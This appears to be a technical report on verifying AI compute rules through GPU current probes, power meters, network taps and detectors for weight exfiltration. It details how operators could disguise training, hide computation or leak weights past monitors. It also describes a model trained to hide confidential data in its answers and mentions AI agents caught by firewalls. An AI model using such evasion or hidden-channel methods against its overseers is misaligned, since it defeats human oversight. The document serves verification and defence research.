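The verifier can buy, calibrate and seal the probe, but needs physical access to the hardware. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a regulator would probably have to monitor continuously on site. A forum post, *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload*, proposes publishing the detection method so that both sides can inspect it, while keeping the measurement times secret. Rahman is also moving towards physical sensors because, according to the Manifund funding proposal *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, an evader could exploit security holes in Nvidia's libraries or the operating system to insert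 false counter readings.

### What five seconds of current reveal

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 930 five-second traces of ordinary work at about 10 million samples per second. They used 17 families of open language models with between 4 billion and 21 billion weights. Each model ran inference and three kinds of training: full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights; LoRA, which trains small added matrices; and gradient accumulation, which processes several small batches before each optimizer update. They recorded each combination of model and task ten times, for a total of 680 traces. The other 250 traces came from 25 workloads that did not involve AI models, such as sorting, copying memory and sitting idle.

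Like Rahman and Tajdari's, the detector uses two random forests in sequence. It reduces each trace to 30 features, none of which depends on the absolute size of the current. Most describe how the signal's power is spread across frequencies, and the rest describe its rhythm, such as how often the chip switches between active and quiet. On model families absent from its examples, the detector correctly classified 97% of traces as training, inference or non-AI work. Always guessing "training" would have scored 55%. The detector's macro-averaged F1 score, which gives the three classes equal weight, was 0.955. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) followed the same design with 300 new traces from an H200 NVL and reached an F1 score of 0.933.

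Such fast sampling was unnecessary for ordinary work. In every phase of training and in inference, at least 98.5% of the signal's power typically lay below 20 kHz, and the phases differed most clearly below 200 Hz. Capturing a frequency takes at least two samples per cycle, so about 40,000 samples per second should be nearly enough. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced their recordings to 38,000 samples per second, roughly the rate of an audio recording, accuracy was still 94.6%. The lowest accuracy at any sampling rate was 92.1%, at twice that speed, so the small differences between rates are probably noise. A slower recorder would be cheaper and would capture less of the fine detail that attackers have used to steal secrets from models.

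### Disguised training and its price

Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training as inference and recorded each on all 17 model families, which added 680 traces. The table compares a detector built only from ordinary traces with one that also had examples of the three disguises not being tested.

| Disguise | Caught with ordinary examples only | Caught with examples of the other disguises |
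|---|---|---|
| Splitting up the optimizer update | 100% | 100% |
| Slowing the training down | 74–92% | 100% |
| Diluting training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Diluting LoRA training with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals that reflect how much detection varied between model families. For diluted LoRA, the interval is so wide that the detector may catch most of these runs or only about half. Detection rose to 86–100% when the detector had examples of diluted LoRA on other models.

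All four disguises slowed training. On the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report the loss, the operator processed 28% to 69% fewer training tokens per second than with full fine-tuning. At a 69% loss, a run takes more than three times as long. Diluted LoRA was the slowest disguise on three of the four models, and the comparison understates its slowdown, since LoRA is normally much faster than full fine-tuning. LoRA also restricts what the model can learn, because most of the model's weights stay fixed. These losses would discourage a company racing its competitors, but the forum post points out that they may not discourage someone preparing for catastrophic misuse, who can pay for the extra compute and wait.

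### Finding the optimizer update

Diluted LoRA is hard to detect because the optimizer update takes up only about 50 milliseconds of a five-second recording, so features calculated over the whole recording barely change. But the update still causes its usual brief dip, which the probe measures as weaker fluctuations in the supply current.

Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that looks for this dip directly. They first calculate the envelope *e*, the root-mean-square current in each half millisecond, which gives about 10,000 values per trace. They then average the envelope over a sliding window of 20 milliseconds, find the lowest average, and compare it with the median of the whole envelope:

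deep_dip = 1 − (lowest 20 ms rolling mean of *e*) / (median of *e*).

Suppose the median is 10 and the lowest rolling mean is 3.2. Then

deep_dip = 1 − 3.2/10 = 0.68,

which is about the typical value for diluted LoRA. For the detector built from ordinary traces, the threshold is 0.40, so the rule changes the label from inference to training. The mean of the envelope would have hidden the event. If the envelope stays at 10 for 99% of the trace and drops to 3.2 for the remaining 1%, its mean is 9.93.

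A chip that briefly goes idle also produces a deep dip, so the rule also requires more than half of the signal's power to lie below 10 kHz in the 20 milliseconds around the lowest point. Optimizer updates meet this condition, whereas an idle chip gives off mostly high-frequency noise and a tone at 500 kHz. A recorder taking 38,000 samples per second could not register that tone properly. Gargiulo and Kulp tested the slower rates only on ordinary traces, so the dip rule may still need a fast recorder.

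With the rule, detection of diluted LoRA rose to 90–100% for the detector built from ordinary traces and to 98–100% for the one that had examples of other disguises. The rule caused no false alarms on the ordinary traces, but only because Gargiulo and Kulp had chosen the threshold to produce none. When they set the threshold on some of the traces and tested it on the rest, the rule added between 0.6 and 2.5 percentage points to the false-alarm rate, with the largest increase for the detector that reached 98–100%. A day contains 17,280 five-second windows, so an increase of 2.5 percentage points would mean about 430 extra false alarms per chip per day. A verifier would need several alarms in a row, or some other confirmation, before acting.

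The dip rule may also be easier to pass in these recordings than in practice. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure every training trace contained at least one complete optimizer update, and for three of the larger models they reduced the number of small batches per update to fit a full cycle. A large training run may go longer than five seconds between updates. All the recordings came from a single GPU. The inference was also unrealistic because it consisted of forward passes over whole blocks of text, like the processing of a prompt, and never generated an answer token by token. Most chatbot traffic involves long stretches of generation.

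### Checking against declared work

Kimpson filled the last of these gaps in November 2026 with the same type of probe and GPU. He recorded 23.4 hours of current, including token-by-token generation, at about 200,000 samples per second. The model was tiny, with 168 million weights. He also changed the detector to test whether the current looks like the work the operator has declared, rather than whether it looks like training. The declared work in this case was generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle.

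The check therefore needs no examples of training or of disguises. It uses an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the recordings at random values of random features. An unusual recording ends up on its own after only a few splits, so the number of splits measures how unusual it is. Kimpson set the threshold at a level that 5% of windows exceeded in separate recordings of declared work. An alarm starts only when three of five consecutive windows cross the threshold.

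The monitor detected all 188 episodes of hidden training in a day of recordings, with a median delay of 3 seconds. The episodes lasted between 5 seconds and 4 minutes, and in each the chip alternated between training and inference. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Kimpson also tested training that ran alongside inference as a separate process. The check flagged every window of it, but he did not run that test continuously. He also did not test an operator who adapts the disguise to the detector, the case in which Rahman and Tajdari's detector did worst.

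The weak point is the recording of declared work, because it has to come from the operator's chips. If the verifier leaves out a permitted activity by mistake, the failure is usually obvious. When the recording included only text generation, for example, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. But an operator who secretly trains while the verifier sets the threshold can make the monitor miss hidden training without any sign of trouble. Adding 18 windows of training to 340 windows of declared work, or 90 seconds in about half an hour, reduced detection of one kind of hidden training to zero. A test with openly declared training would not have revealed the problem, because the monitor still flagged over 99% of that training. The verifier would need an independent way to confirm what the chip was doing during that half hour.

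### Power profiles of servers and buildings

Putting a probe on every GPU would be a large undertaking at a site with 100,000 of them. Metering a rack or a whole building would be much easier, but the meter would record the combined power draw of many chips, along with that of other processors, fans and cooling.

Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, used the power units in a rack to measure the power drawn by a server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. The manufacturer rates the server at 10.2 kilowatts. It drew 1.86 kilowatts when idle, a median of 7.92 kilowatts while training a language model, and never more than about 8.5 kilowatts, even in a stress test. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, found that a single H100, rated at 700 watts, drew 72.5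 watts when idle and 696 watts in a stress test. When one of their four-GPU servers, rated at 3.52 kilowatts, answered a steady stream of requests, its power levelled off near 2.8 kilowatts at about 25 requests per second.

High power is poor evidence of training, since a busy inference server can draw nearly as much. Rated power also overstates what a building will use. Vercellino and colleagues simulated a year of operation using their measurements and records of how people use such sites. A simulated training and fine-tuning site rated at 10 megawatts peaked at about 7.3 megawatts, even with every server in use, and an inference site rated at 1 megawatt peaked at 0.8 megawatts.

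Changes in power over time are more informative. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes dips when all the GPUs wait for data, as well as cycles in which heavy work alternates with short idle intervals. Inference may involve smaller groups of synchronised servers, so its swings are smaller. Training doesn't always follow one regular pattern, though. When Vercellino and colleagues trained an image generator on 16 servers, total power swung between about 12 and 48 kilowatts, largely because training paused at intervals to generate test images, which is inference.

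### Finding training at the building's meter

Kimpson and colleagues had no recordings from a real facility in which to look for training's once-a-second cycle, so they simulated a facility. One large job accounted for 90% of the peak computing power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The detector had to tell whether the large job was training or inference.

A search for one fixed frequency works badly because the cycle drifts. Every GPU waits for the slowest one, so an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow the whole run for seconds or hours. Kimpson and colleagues instead used a Viterbi tracker, a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research. It divides the recording into short stretches and finds the sequence of frequencies with the most total signal, allowing only a small change in frequency from one stretch to the next. Noise may produce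 a strong peak in one stretch, but it rarely produces a series of strong peaks at nearby frequencies. With a meter that took at least two readings per second, the tracker detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Of eight disguises, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the tracker, and its strongest form hid training in 73% of the five-minute recordings. Over a whole day, the tracker still caught at least 87% of such runs, with false alarms on 0.1% of honest ones. The disguise didn't slow the chips, but in small experiments models needed 93% to 267% more computation to learn as well as they would have without it.

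These results depend on power swings reaching the meter. Electrical engineers are working to prevent that, because sudden swings can destabilise the grid and damage generators. *EasyRider* describes a rack-level power supply that uses batteries, capacitors and inductors to turn an instant 80% drop into a gradual change over tens of seconds. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) proposes another such supply. Smoothing over tens of seconds would erase most of a one-second cycle. An operator would have a good reason to install this equipment, so a smooth reading would not be suspicious in itself. The verifier would have to measure power between the smoothing equipment and the GPUs, which would require many meters inside the building instead of one at its edge.

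### From energy to operations

Rules on AI development often depend on how much computation a training run used. California's SB 53, for instance, sets its threshold for frontier models at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could estimate this number by measuring the energy the chips use and multiplying it by their efficiency:

*N* = *ηE*,

where *N* is the number of operations, *E* is the energy in joules and *η* is the number of operations per joule.

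Suppose a GPU draws 700 watts and performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, which is about 40% of an H100's advertised maximum for 16-bit arithmetic. Each operation then takes

700 / (4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 1.75 × 10<sup>−12</sup> joules,

or 1.75 picojoules. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes 1.75 × 10<sup>14</sup> joules, or about 49 gigawatt-hours. With 100,000 GPUs, it would last 29 days and draw 70 megawatts. Nobody could hide that much electricity from a meter, though the operator could say that it went to inference.

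The 49 gigawatt-hours cover only the GPUs. Latif and colleagues measured a server that drew 990 watts per GPU while training a language model, including the power for its processors and fans. At that rate, the run would use 69 gigawatt-hours. According to Vercellino and colleagues, computing equipment accounts for at most about 90% of a site's load, so the building's meter would show at least 76 gigawatt-hours. A verifier who mistook that total for GPU energy alone would overestimate the computation by more than half.

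The larger uncertainty is in *η*. If the GPUs perform 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second at the same power, 49 gigawatt-hours correspond to 1.25 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If they perform only 2 × 10<sup>14</sup>, the same energy corresponds to 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, half the threshold. Variation of this size occurs in ordinary use. Latif and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice, each time with 200 passes over the same pictures. The run used 123 kilowatt-hours with small batches and 30 with large ones, although the amount of useful arithmetic was almost the same. Idle power explains only part of the gap, since without it the two runs would have used about 73 and 20 kilowatt-hours.

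An operator can exploit this uncertainty deliberately. In their separate study of Nvidia's A100, Kimpson and colleagues worked out how much hidden computation a perfect power meter could fail to rule out, if the verifier knows that the declared work really ran and in which number format. As a fraction of the machine's capacity, the limit is

*β* = min[ *h*(*r*<sub>hi</sub> − *r*<sub>lo</sub>)/*r*<sub>c</sub> + *b*, (1 − *h*)*γ* ].

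Here *h* is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, *r*<sub>hi</sub> and *r*<sub>lo</sub> are the most and least energy that a declared operation might take, and *r*<sub>c</sub> is the least that a hidden operation might take. The term *b* allows for uncertainty about how much power the chip uses for things other than arithmetic, and *γ* is the speed of hidden operations relative to declared ones. The left-hand expression is the hidden work that the unexplained energy could power, and the right-hand expression is the hidden work that fits into the machine's spare time.

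For declared work in 16-bit arithmetic and hidden work in 8-bit arithmetic, their measurements gave *r*<sub>hi</sub> = 2.19, *r*<sub>lo</sub> = 1.10 and *r*<sub>c</sub> = 0.51 picojoules, with *b* at about 0.26 and *γ* = 2. The worst case occurs when the declared work uses 42% of the machine:

0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16 and (1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16.

The A100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as arithmetic in the declared format, so the meter could miss more operations than the whole machine can perform in that format.

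That figure is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that every uncertain quantity simultaneously takes the value most helpful to the cheater, and the hidden operations that use the least energy in the calculation only multiply zeros, which achieves nothing. In a demonstration with matched energy use, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of the machine's capacity. If the hidden work also has to use 16-bit arithmetic, as serious training probably would, the theoretical limit falls to 0.66.

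A verifier can lower the limit on hidden work further by rerunning the declared work on trusted hardware and measuring the energy it uses. This brings the limit down to 0.34, but only if the verifier also knows the clock speed of the operator's chips, and no method of checking that speed independently is ready for use. If the verifier doesn't know the clock speed, the limit stays near 1. The lowest figure, 0.059, also requires that the hidden work use at least as much energy per operation as the parts of a real language model that Kimpson and colleagues measured, and that the chip not be cold at the start. If that figure applied to a whole site as well as to one chip, a facility capable of 10<sup>27</sup> operations a year could still hide almost 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> of them.

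Small experiments with easier workloads have given much better estimates. A researcher first tried the method on a Jetson Orin Nano, a single-board computer from Nvidia, and then on two V100s, GPUs that companies once used to train leading models. The simple estimator subtracts the idle power and a fixed overhead from the measured energy, then divides the rest by the energy per operation, which is learned from runs of known size. On the Jetson, the average error was 4.5% across 21 training set-ups. On the V100s, with 88 set-ups, the median error was 12.9% using power alone. Adding measurements of memory activity and of traffic between the GPUs raised the simple estimator's error to 15.1%, while a small neural network reduced the error to 10.4%.

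These errors are small largely because the runs were similar. All the V100 runs used 16-bit arithmetic and kept the chips busy at least 80% of the time, so the energy per operation varied much less than an operator could make it vary. The power readings also came from the boards' own sensors, which an operator could falsify. When the researcher changed the training set-up to mislead the V100 estimator, the most effective approach raised the median error to about 25%, and the worst estimate was 41% too low. An error of that size would make a run of 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations appear to be just at the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold.

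## Tapping and fingerprinting network traffic

A power meter can show that a cluster is busy, but a verifier who taps the cables carrying its instructions and results can later compare that traffic with the work the operator declared. Baker and colleagues list six kinds of evidence that governments could use to check an agreement on AI: network taps, chip security features, analog sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work. Stock exchanges already use devices similar to these taps. The German exchange operator Deutsche Börse has dozens that record trading messages with exact times, according to Cankaya (2026) in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*.

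### Copying light from a fibre

Most data-centre cables longer than a few metres are glass fibres carrying pulses of light. The simplest way to tap one is with a passive splitter, a piece of fused fibre that diverts a fixed share of the light into a second branch. The splitter has no software or power supply and sends no messages. The machines at either end communicate as before, but receive slightly weaker light.

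If a fraction *f* of the light continues to the receiver, the loss in decibels is −10 log<sub>10</sub> *f*. With a splitter that lets 90% through, the live link loses about 0.46 decibels, plus up to 0.3 for imperfections and joints. The monitoring branch gets the other 10%, which is 10 decibels below what the transmitter sent. On a common type of 400-gigabit link, a sensitive receiver on that branch would get between 0.3 decibels less light than it needs and 2.7 decibels more, depending on the transmitter. Diverting 5% instead reduces the loss on the live link but halves the light left for the monitor.

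Cankaya finds optical splitters workable on single-mode fibre, which data centres use for longer links, but barely workable on the cheaper multimode fibre they often use for short ones. Even on single-mode fibre, losing half a decibel of light to a splitter would probably cause more failures across a large fleet, because Meta's measurements of its own network show that many links already receive little light. Splitters do not work on copper cables, where a tap has to read the electrical signal and send it out again. This adds delay and requires help from the equipment's manufacturer.

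A splitter also works in reverse, so light sent into the monitoring branch would travel back into the operator's fibre. The operator might therefore fear that a tap gives the verifier a way into its network. An optical isolator prevents this by letting light pass in one direction only. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies the same optics to the monitor's output, so that the operator receives a copy of everything the monitor sends to the verifier but cannot alter it.

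### Committing, sampling and recomputing

An operator would be unlikely to hand over raw traffic, which can include model weights and customers' messages, so the tap sends the verifier only hashes. A hash is a short number, 256 bits in this design, that a standard formula computes from a block of data. Changing a single bit of the data gives a very different hash, and nobody knows how to recover the data from its hash. Once the verifier has a hash and its timestamp, the operator can no longer swap the data for something that looks more innocent, because the replacement would not match the hash.

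The operator stores the original data and declares which models and programs ran. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator sends the data for each one to a separate, guarded cluster. The cluster checks that the data match the hash, reruns the declared work and compares the result with the recorded traffic. The verifier learns whether the check passed but does not receive the data.

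In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token. The model generates 120 tokens for one prompt and 70 for another. The first hash covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier challenges that hash, the operator must supply both prompts and both answers, and the guarded cluster must reproduce all 150 packets exactly.

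If a fraction *p* of the hashes has no honest explanation and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>.

With 1% of the hashes unexplained, 300 checks find at least one with a probability of 95%.

Each hash has to cover enough data to prevent guessing. If it covered a single token in a predictable wrapper, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary and look up the right one. Cankaya and colleagues consider a verifier with a chip as fast as those used for mining bitcoin, which could try 5.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> hashes in a month. If *V* different tokens could plausibly come next at each position, the longest sequence the chip could be sure of guessing has

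log(5.2 × 10<sup>20</sup>) / log *V*

tokens. That is 3.9 tokens if any of the 200,000 might follow, and 6.9 if only 1,000 are plausible. Hashing 100 packets at a time removes the problem, at the price of more recomputation for each challenge.

A hash of a packet's contents doesn't cover its header, which contains addresses, connection numbers and other delivery details. Some header fields can hold almost any value, so an operator could hide data in them. The proposed gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers, because fixed values would make connections easier for outsiders to hijack. If either side chose the random numbers alone, it could use them to send messages. Each side therefore commits to a number before either reveals one, and the gateway combines the two. The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so their timing carries less information.

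Storing a site's outgoing traffic is affordable. A site with 100,000 GPUs generating 200 million tokens per second, each sent in about 200 bytes of packaging, would send out 1.26 × 10<sup>18</sup> bytes a year. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the hard drives to store this would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a site. The operator could store far less by keeping only the tokens and rebuilding the packaging when needed.

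Matching hashes show that the declared work could have produced the recorded traffic, but not that the chips did nothing else. Cankaya and colleagues argue that enough successful checks would rule out hidden work, because the operator would have had no time or spare capacity for it. That follows only if the verifier also knows how fully the declared work occupied the chips, which the paper leaves to other measurements.

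### Traffic at the edge and inside the cluster

North-south traffic, which enters and leaves the cluster, is surprisingly light. Cankaya takes a unit of 256 GPUs that writes about 385,000 tokens per second for customers. In a common format, a single word travels inside some 250 bytes of packaging, which gives

385,000 × 250 bytes ≈ 96 megabytes per second, or 0.77 gigabits per second.

An ordinary network card could handle that. For a site with 200,000 GPUs, the total traffic is about 600 gigabits per second. Even if the real traffic were a hundred times heavier, the parts for the taps would cost about $885,000, or 0.01% of what xAI's Colossus 1 data centre cost. At these rates the taps can be active, meaning they receive the data, clean it up and send it on, and customers would not notice the delay.

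East-west traffic, between machines inside the cluster, is far heavier. The links that join one 256-GPU unit to the others can carry up to 205 terabits per second, more than 250,000 times the unit's traffic with customers. That is too much to record in full, so Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on each of these links and an optical switch behind the splitters to connect a randomly chosen link to the recorder. Traffic between chips and storage is lighter, and the taps could hash all of it.

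| Traffic | Rate for 256 GPUs | What the tap records | Cost, as a share of the data centre | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North-south | 0.77 gigabits per second when serving customers | Hashes of everything | About 0.01% | Prompts, answers and commands |
| East-west, to and from storage | About 1.5 terabits per second on average | Hashes of everything | 0.3–0.5% | Which models and datasets the chips load, and when they save a model |
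| East-west, between chips | Up to 205 terabits per second | Random samples, around 0.01% | 0.2–1.5% | Gradients and other intermediate results |

The costs cover parts only. Cankaya's storage figures are also inconsistent. An appendix gives 0.6–0.75% for the storage taps, but the parts it lists add up to the lower range in the table. Replacing unsuitable fibre equipment would add about 0.3%.

Sampling only 0.01% of traffic can still expose a hidden training run, because the gradients from a whole batch of text are effectively unique to that batch. If a tap had a 1 in 10,000 chance of catching each exchange of gradients, it would have a 95% chance of catching at least one over 30,000 exchanges. A run that exchanged gradients once a second would reach that number in a little over eight hours. The verifier would then have to show that the sample did not belong to any declared run. Repeating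 a calculation can give slightly different final digits, so the tap would have to store the sampled numbers themselves rather than a hash of them. This analysis would use the traffic between chips to check that a cluster ran only what the operator claimed, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem.

Sampling traffic between units also misses any traffic that stays inside a unit. A single pod can link more than 9,000 of Google's AI chips, enough to complete a leading company's training run without any traffic between pods. Nvidia connects 72 GPUs by copper within a rack and plans racks with 576. Cankaya thinks one of the larger racks could train what counted as a frontier model in April 2026. For such hardware, the verifier would have to depend mainly on the north-south and storage taps.

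Encryption is usually a manageable problem. Cankaya says north-south traffic is often readable by the time it reaches the building, because providers decrypt customers' connections elsewhere. Cankaya and colleagues assume it arrives encrypted, and place their tap behind the gateway inside the building that decrypts it. In both cases the operator normally holds the keys and can give them to the guarded cluster after a session ends. East-west traffic is mostly unencrypted today, except under Nvidia's confidential computing, which keeps the keys inside the hardware so that even the operator cannot obtain them. If its use spreads, an agreement would have to require unencrypted traffic on the tapped links or rely on Nvidia's chips to enforce the rules.

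A shortage of optical switches could delay east-west taps more than cost would. Equipping the 100 million or so high-end GPUs expected by 2027 would take about 390,000 switches. Manufacturers made roughly 10,000 in 2023 and, according to one forecast, will make just over 50,000 in 2029. Cankaya therefore suggests starting with north-south taps, then adding storage taps within about a year.

### What a hidden computation would have to do

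To run undeclared work on tapped hardware, an operator would have to get the instructions in, load any undeclared model without the storage taps recording it, avoid unexplained traffic between machines, and get the results out. Every step would have to succeed each time. Getting instructions in is the easy part, because customers' prompts can contain almost anything. Getting results out is harder, because the verifier can rerun the declared model on the recorded prompts to determine the expected answers.

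How hard it is to sneak data past a network tap depends on how much the operator wants to remove. Cankaya considers a site with 100,000 GPUs that produces 100 million tokens per second. Secretly removing a thousandth of that output would take 1.6 to 3.2 megabits per second, at 16 to 32 bits per token. Cankaya guesses that with all the countermeasures in place, an operator could still get roughly 100 bits per second past the tap, but nobody has tested this figure against real traffic.

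Cankaya and colleagues get a much higher number because rerunning a model does not always reproduce its text exactly, and an operator could hide data in the differences. They estimate this leak at about 0.1 bits per token. For the same 100,000 GPUs, that is 10 megabits per second, several times what the operator would need. Their worst case, 200,000 GPUs running at full capacity, is 40 megabits per second, enough to remove a terabyte in under three days. The other leaks they examine are far smaller. For example, faked hardware failures could carry about a kilobit per day across the whole site.

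Even 100 bits per second, at 16 bits per token, would carry about 540,000 tokens a day, the length of several novels. The taps could therefore stop an operator from secretly serving millions of customers or moving a large model long before they could stop a hidden research project from sending out its findings.

### Limiting how much data can leave

The simplest traffic measure ignores the content and counts the outgoing bytes. Companies can use it against thieves as well as under an agreement. A terabyte is 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits, so if a model's weights fill one terabyte and the outgoing connection carries 1 megabit per second, copying them takes

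8 × 10<sup>12</sup> / 10<sup>6</sup> = 8 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds,

or about 93 days. That gives the company three months to notice.

The limit on outgoing traffic has to apply to the whole site. If 10,000 servers could each send 1 megabit per second, and each leaked a different part of the weights, they could send out a terabyte of weights in 800 seconds. The limit also has to leave room for customers. A company that sends out a terabyte of answers a day needs an average of 93 megabits per second, and a thief who took over that entire connection could steal the weights in a day. Someone would notice that customers had stopped getting answers, but a more careful thief might use 1% of the traffic and take 100 days. A tight limit is easiest to keep on machines that store weights but do not serve customers.

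In May 2025 Anthropic reported that it had put "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around the systems that hold its model weights. The company called them more experimental than its other security measures. It said that introducing them had improved its monitoring by forcing it to work out how data leaves its systems. It hoped to lower the bandwidth limits until an intruder could not remove the weights before being caught, and gave no figures. The security standard in that report covers criminals, ordinary insiders and untargeted attacks by states, but not a government that specifically targets Anthropic.

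Anthropic also raised the possibility of eventually keeping weights on networks with no outside connection. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company doubted in May 2026 that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two, but by October it had built prototype environments and planned to run inference in isolated ones in the near future. The roadmap doesn't mention bandwidth limits, though Anthropic removes some security details from the public version.

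Ordinary firewalls also monitor outgoing connections, and their alarms have already caught AI agents. But neither a firewall nor a byte count can find stolen data hidden in a server's answers to customers.

### Hidden data in ordinary answers

At most points in an answer, several next words would be reasonable. A compromised server could choose among them in a way that spells out stolen data, and the text would still read normally. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, detect this by recomputing the choices. For each token, the model gives every candidate *i* a score *l*<sub>i</sub>. The software adds a random number *g*<sub>i</sub> and picks the candidate with the highest total:

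*y*\* = arg max<sub>i</sub> (*l*<sub>i</sub>/*T* + *g*<sub>i</sub>),

where *T* is a setting that controls how varied the text is. The random numbers come from a seed that the server has to fix in advance. A trusted machine with the same model, prompt and seed can therefore recompute *y*\* and compare it with the token the customer received. It can process a finished answer in one pass, which is typically 3 to 10 times faster than writing it.

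Honest servers also produce mismatches, because GPUs can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different totals, which is enough to swap two nearly tied candidates. The detector has to tolerate such swaps, and a thief can imitate them. In a test on a 30-billion-weight Qwen model, Rinberg and colleagues calculated that a thief could still use some of the theoretical capacity, but less than 0.5%. At that rate, a theft that would take one day at full capacity would take more than 200 days. The model's vocabulary has 151,936 tokens, so each token could carry at most log<sub>2</sub> 151,936 ≈ 17.2 bits, and 0.5% of that is 0.086 bits, which is the source of the gateway paper's figure of 0.1 bits per token.

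The paper's abstract puts the false-alarm rate below 10<sup>−2</sup>, but its list of contributions gives 10<sup>−2</sup>%, a hundred times lower. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) show why the rate matters in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. On the four models they tested, between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one mismatch. They turned the earlier method into an alarm that sounded at the first token it classed as dangerous. The alarm went off on nearly every stream of 250 honest answers and completely missed the simpler of two attacks. This is one possible, and harsh, reading of the original method, which does not specify how to combine evidence over time.

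Their own detector collects evidence from one answer to the next. It looks for mismatches where the top two candidates were far apart, since rounding rarely explains those. Its score starts at 1, and each answer multiplies it by

1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*),

where *A* is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it does not, *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and *λ* sets how strongly the score reacts. Suppose *q* = 0.05 and *λ* = 10. A suspicious answer multiplies the score by 10.5, and any other answer halves it. On honest traffic the average factor is 0.05 × 10.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. The detector averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of "far apart", and sounds the alarm at 200. The chance of a false alarm is then at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts, provided that the prompts, the model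 and the software stay as they were when the verifier measured *q*.

The detector caught every stream in which the thief did not know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues made 1,000 streams by resampling recorded answers, which is weaker evidence than 1,000 separate recordings. A thief who knows the seed can leak more cautiously. On one Qwen model, the detector caught all such leaks at 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 answers. On another, it caught none at 0.030 bits per token within 250 answers, because that model's mismatches vary more even when nothing is being leaked, which hides the thief's.

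How quickly data leaks at 0.030 bits per token depends on how much text the site produces. A site producing a terabyte of plain text a day, or about 250 billion tokens, would take nearly three years to leak a one-terabyte model. The 200,000 fully occupied GPUs in the gateway paper produce over a hundred times as much text and would leak the same model in about eight days. Either site could leak a password in minutes.

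Making inference exactly repeatable would close most of this gap, since every mismatch would then be suspicious. Cankaya and colleagues note that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has released software that does this for a large model, supposedly with little loss of speed. Anthropic, which employs one author of both detection papers, has built a prototype that checks whether the answers it sends customers come from a particular set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all tokens passing through its internal systems, and it has already used the signatures to find one rare, harmless fault.

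Recomputation cannot detect hidden data if the model itself was trained to hide it, because a trusted machine running the same weights would produce the same tokens. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) studies a case in which a bank runs an open model on its own computers, unaware that someone has trained it to encode confidential details from its prompts in its public answers. The paper looks for signs of this in the model's internal activity. To evade detection, the attacker has to train the model so that a simple detector cannot distinguish that activity from the original model's. A company that distrusts its own model would likewise have to examine the model as well as its traffic.

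### Keeping signals inside the enclosure

Everything above assumes that data can leave only through the tapped cables, but computers also emit radio waves and sound, and they affect the power lines and cooling water connected to them. An operator who controls the building could hide devices that use any of these to leak data. In April 2026 Cankaya judged the risk negligible with basic precautions, citing about 1,000 bits per second as one of the fastest leaks demonstrated from a disconnected computer. A month later, *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described an experiment in which radio emissions from ordinary memory chips carried 100,000 bits per second through a concrete wall. Purpose-built devices have sent megabits per second through solid metal. Heat and magnetic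 fields change too slowly to carry much data.

MIRI does not try to stop every leak. Its aim is to keep the total to a few kilobits per second, using a limit from information theory:

*C* = *B* log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *S*/*N*).

Here *C* is the most data a channel can carry per second, *B* is the range of frequencies available, and *S*/*N* is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. Shielding lowers *S*, and a jammer raises *N*. Limiting a channel with a billion hertz of bandwidth to 1 kilobit per second requires a signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise, or 62 decibels below it. Some existing shielded rooms weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, but they do not have to let in the airflow, power cables and fibres that AI servers need. MIRI therefore combines cheaper shielding with other defences.

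| Route | Main defences in MIRI's example design |
|---|---|
| Radio | Sheet-metal enclosure, jammers, and antennas that listen for unexpected signals |
| Power cables | Filters, plus added noise at the low frequencies that filters let through |
| Sound in the air | The same enclosure, with metal sheets between racks and listening sensors |
| Vibration through solids | Air gaps between racks and vibration-damping mounts |
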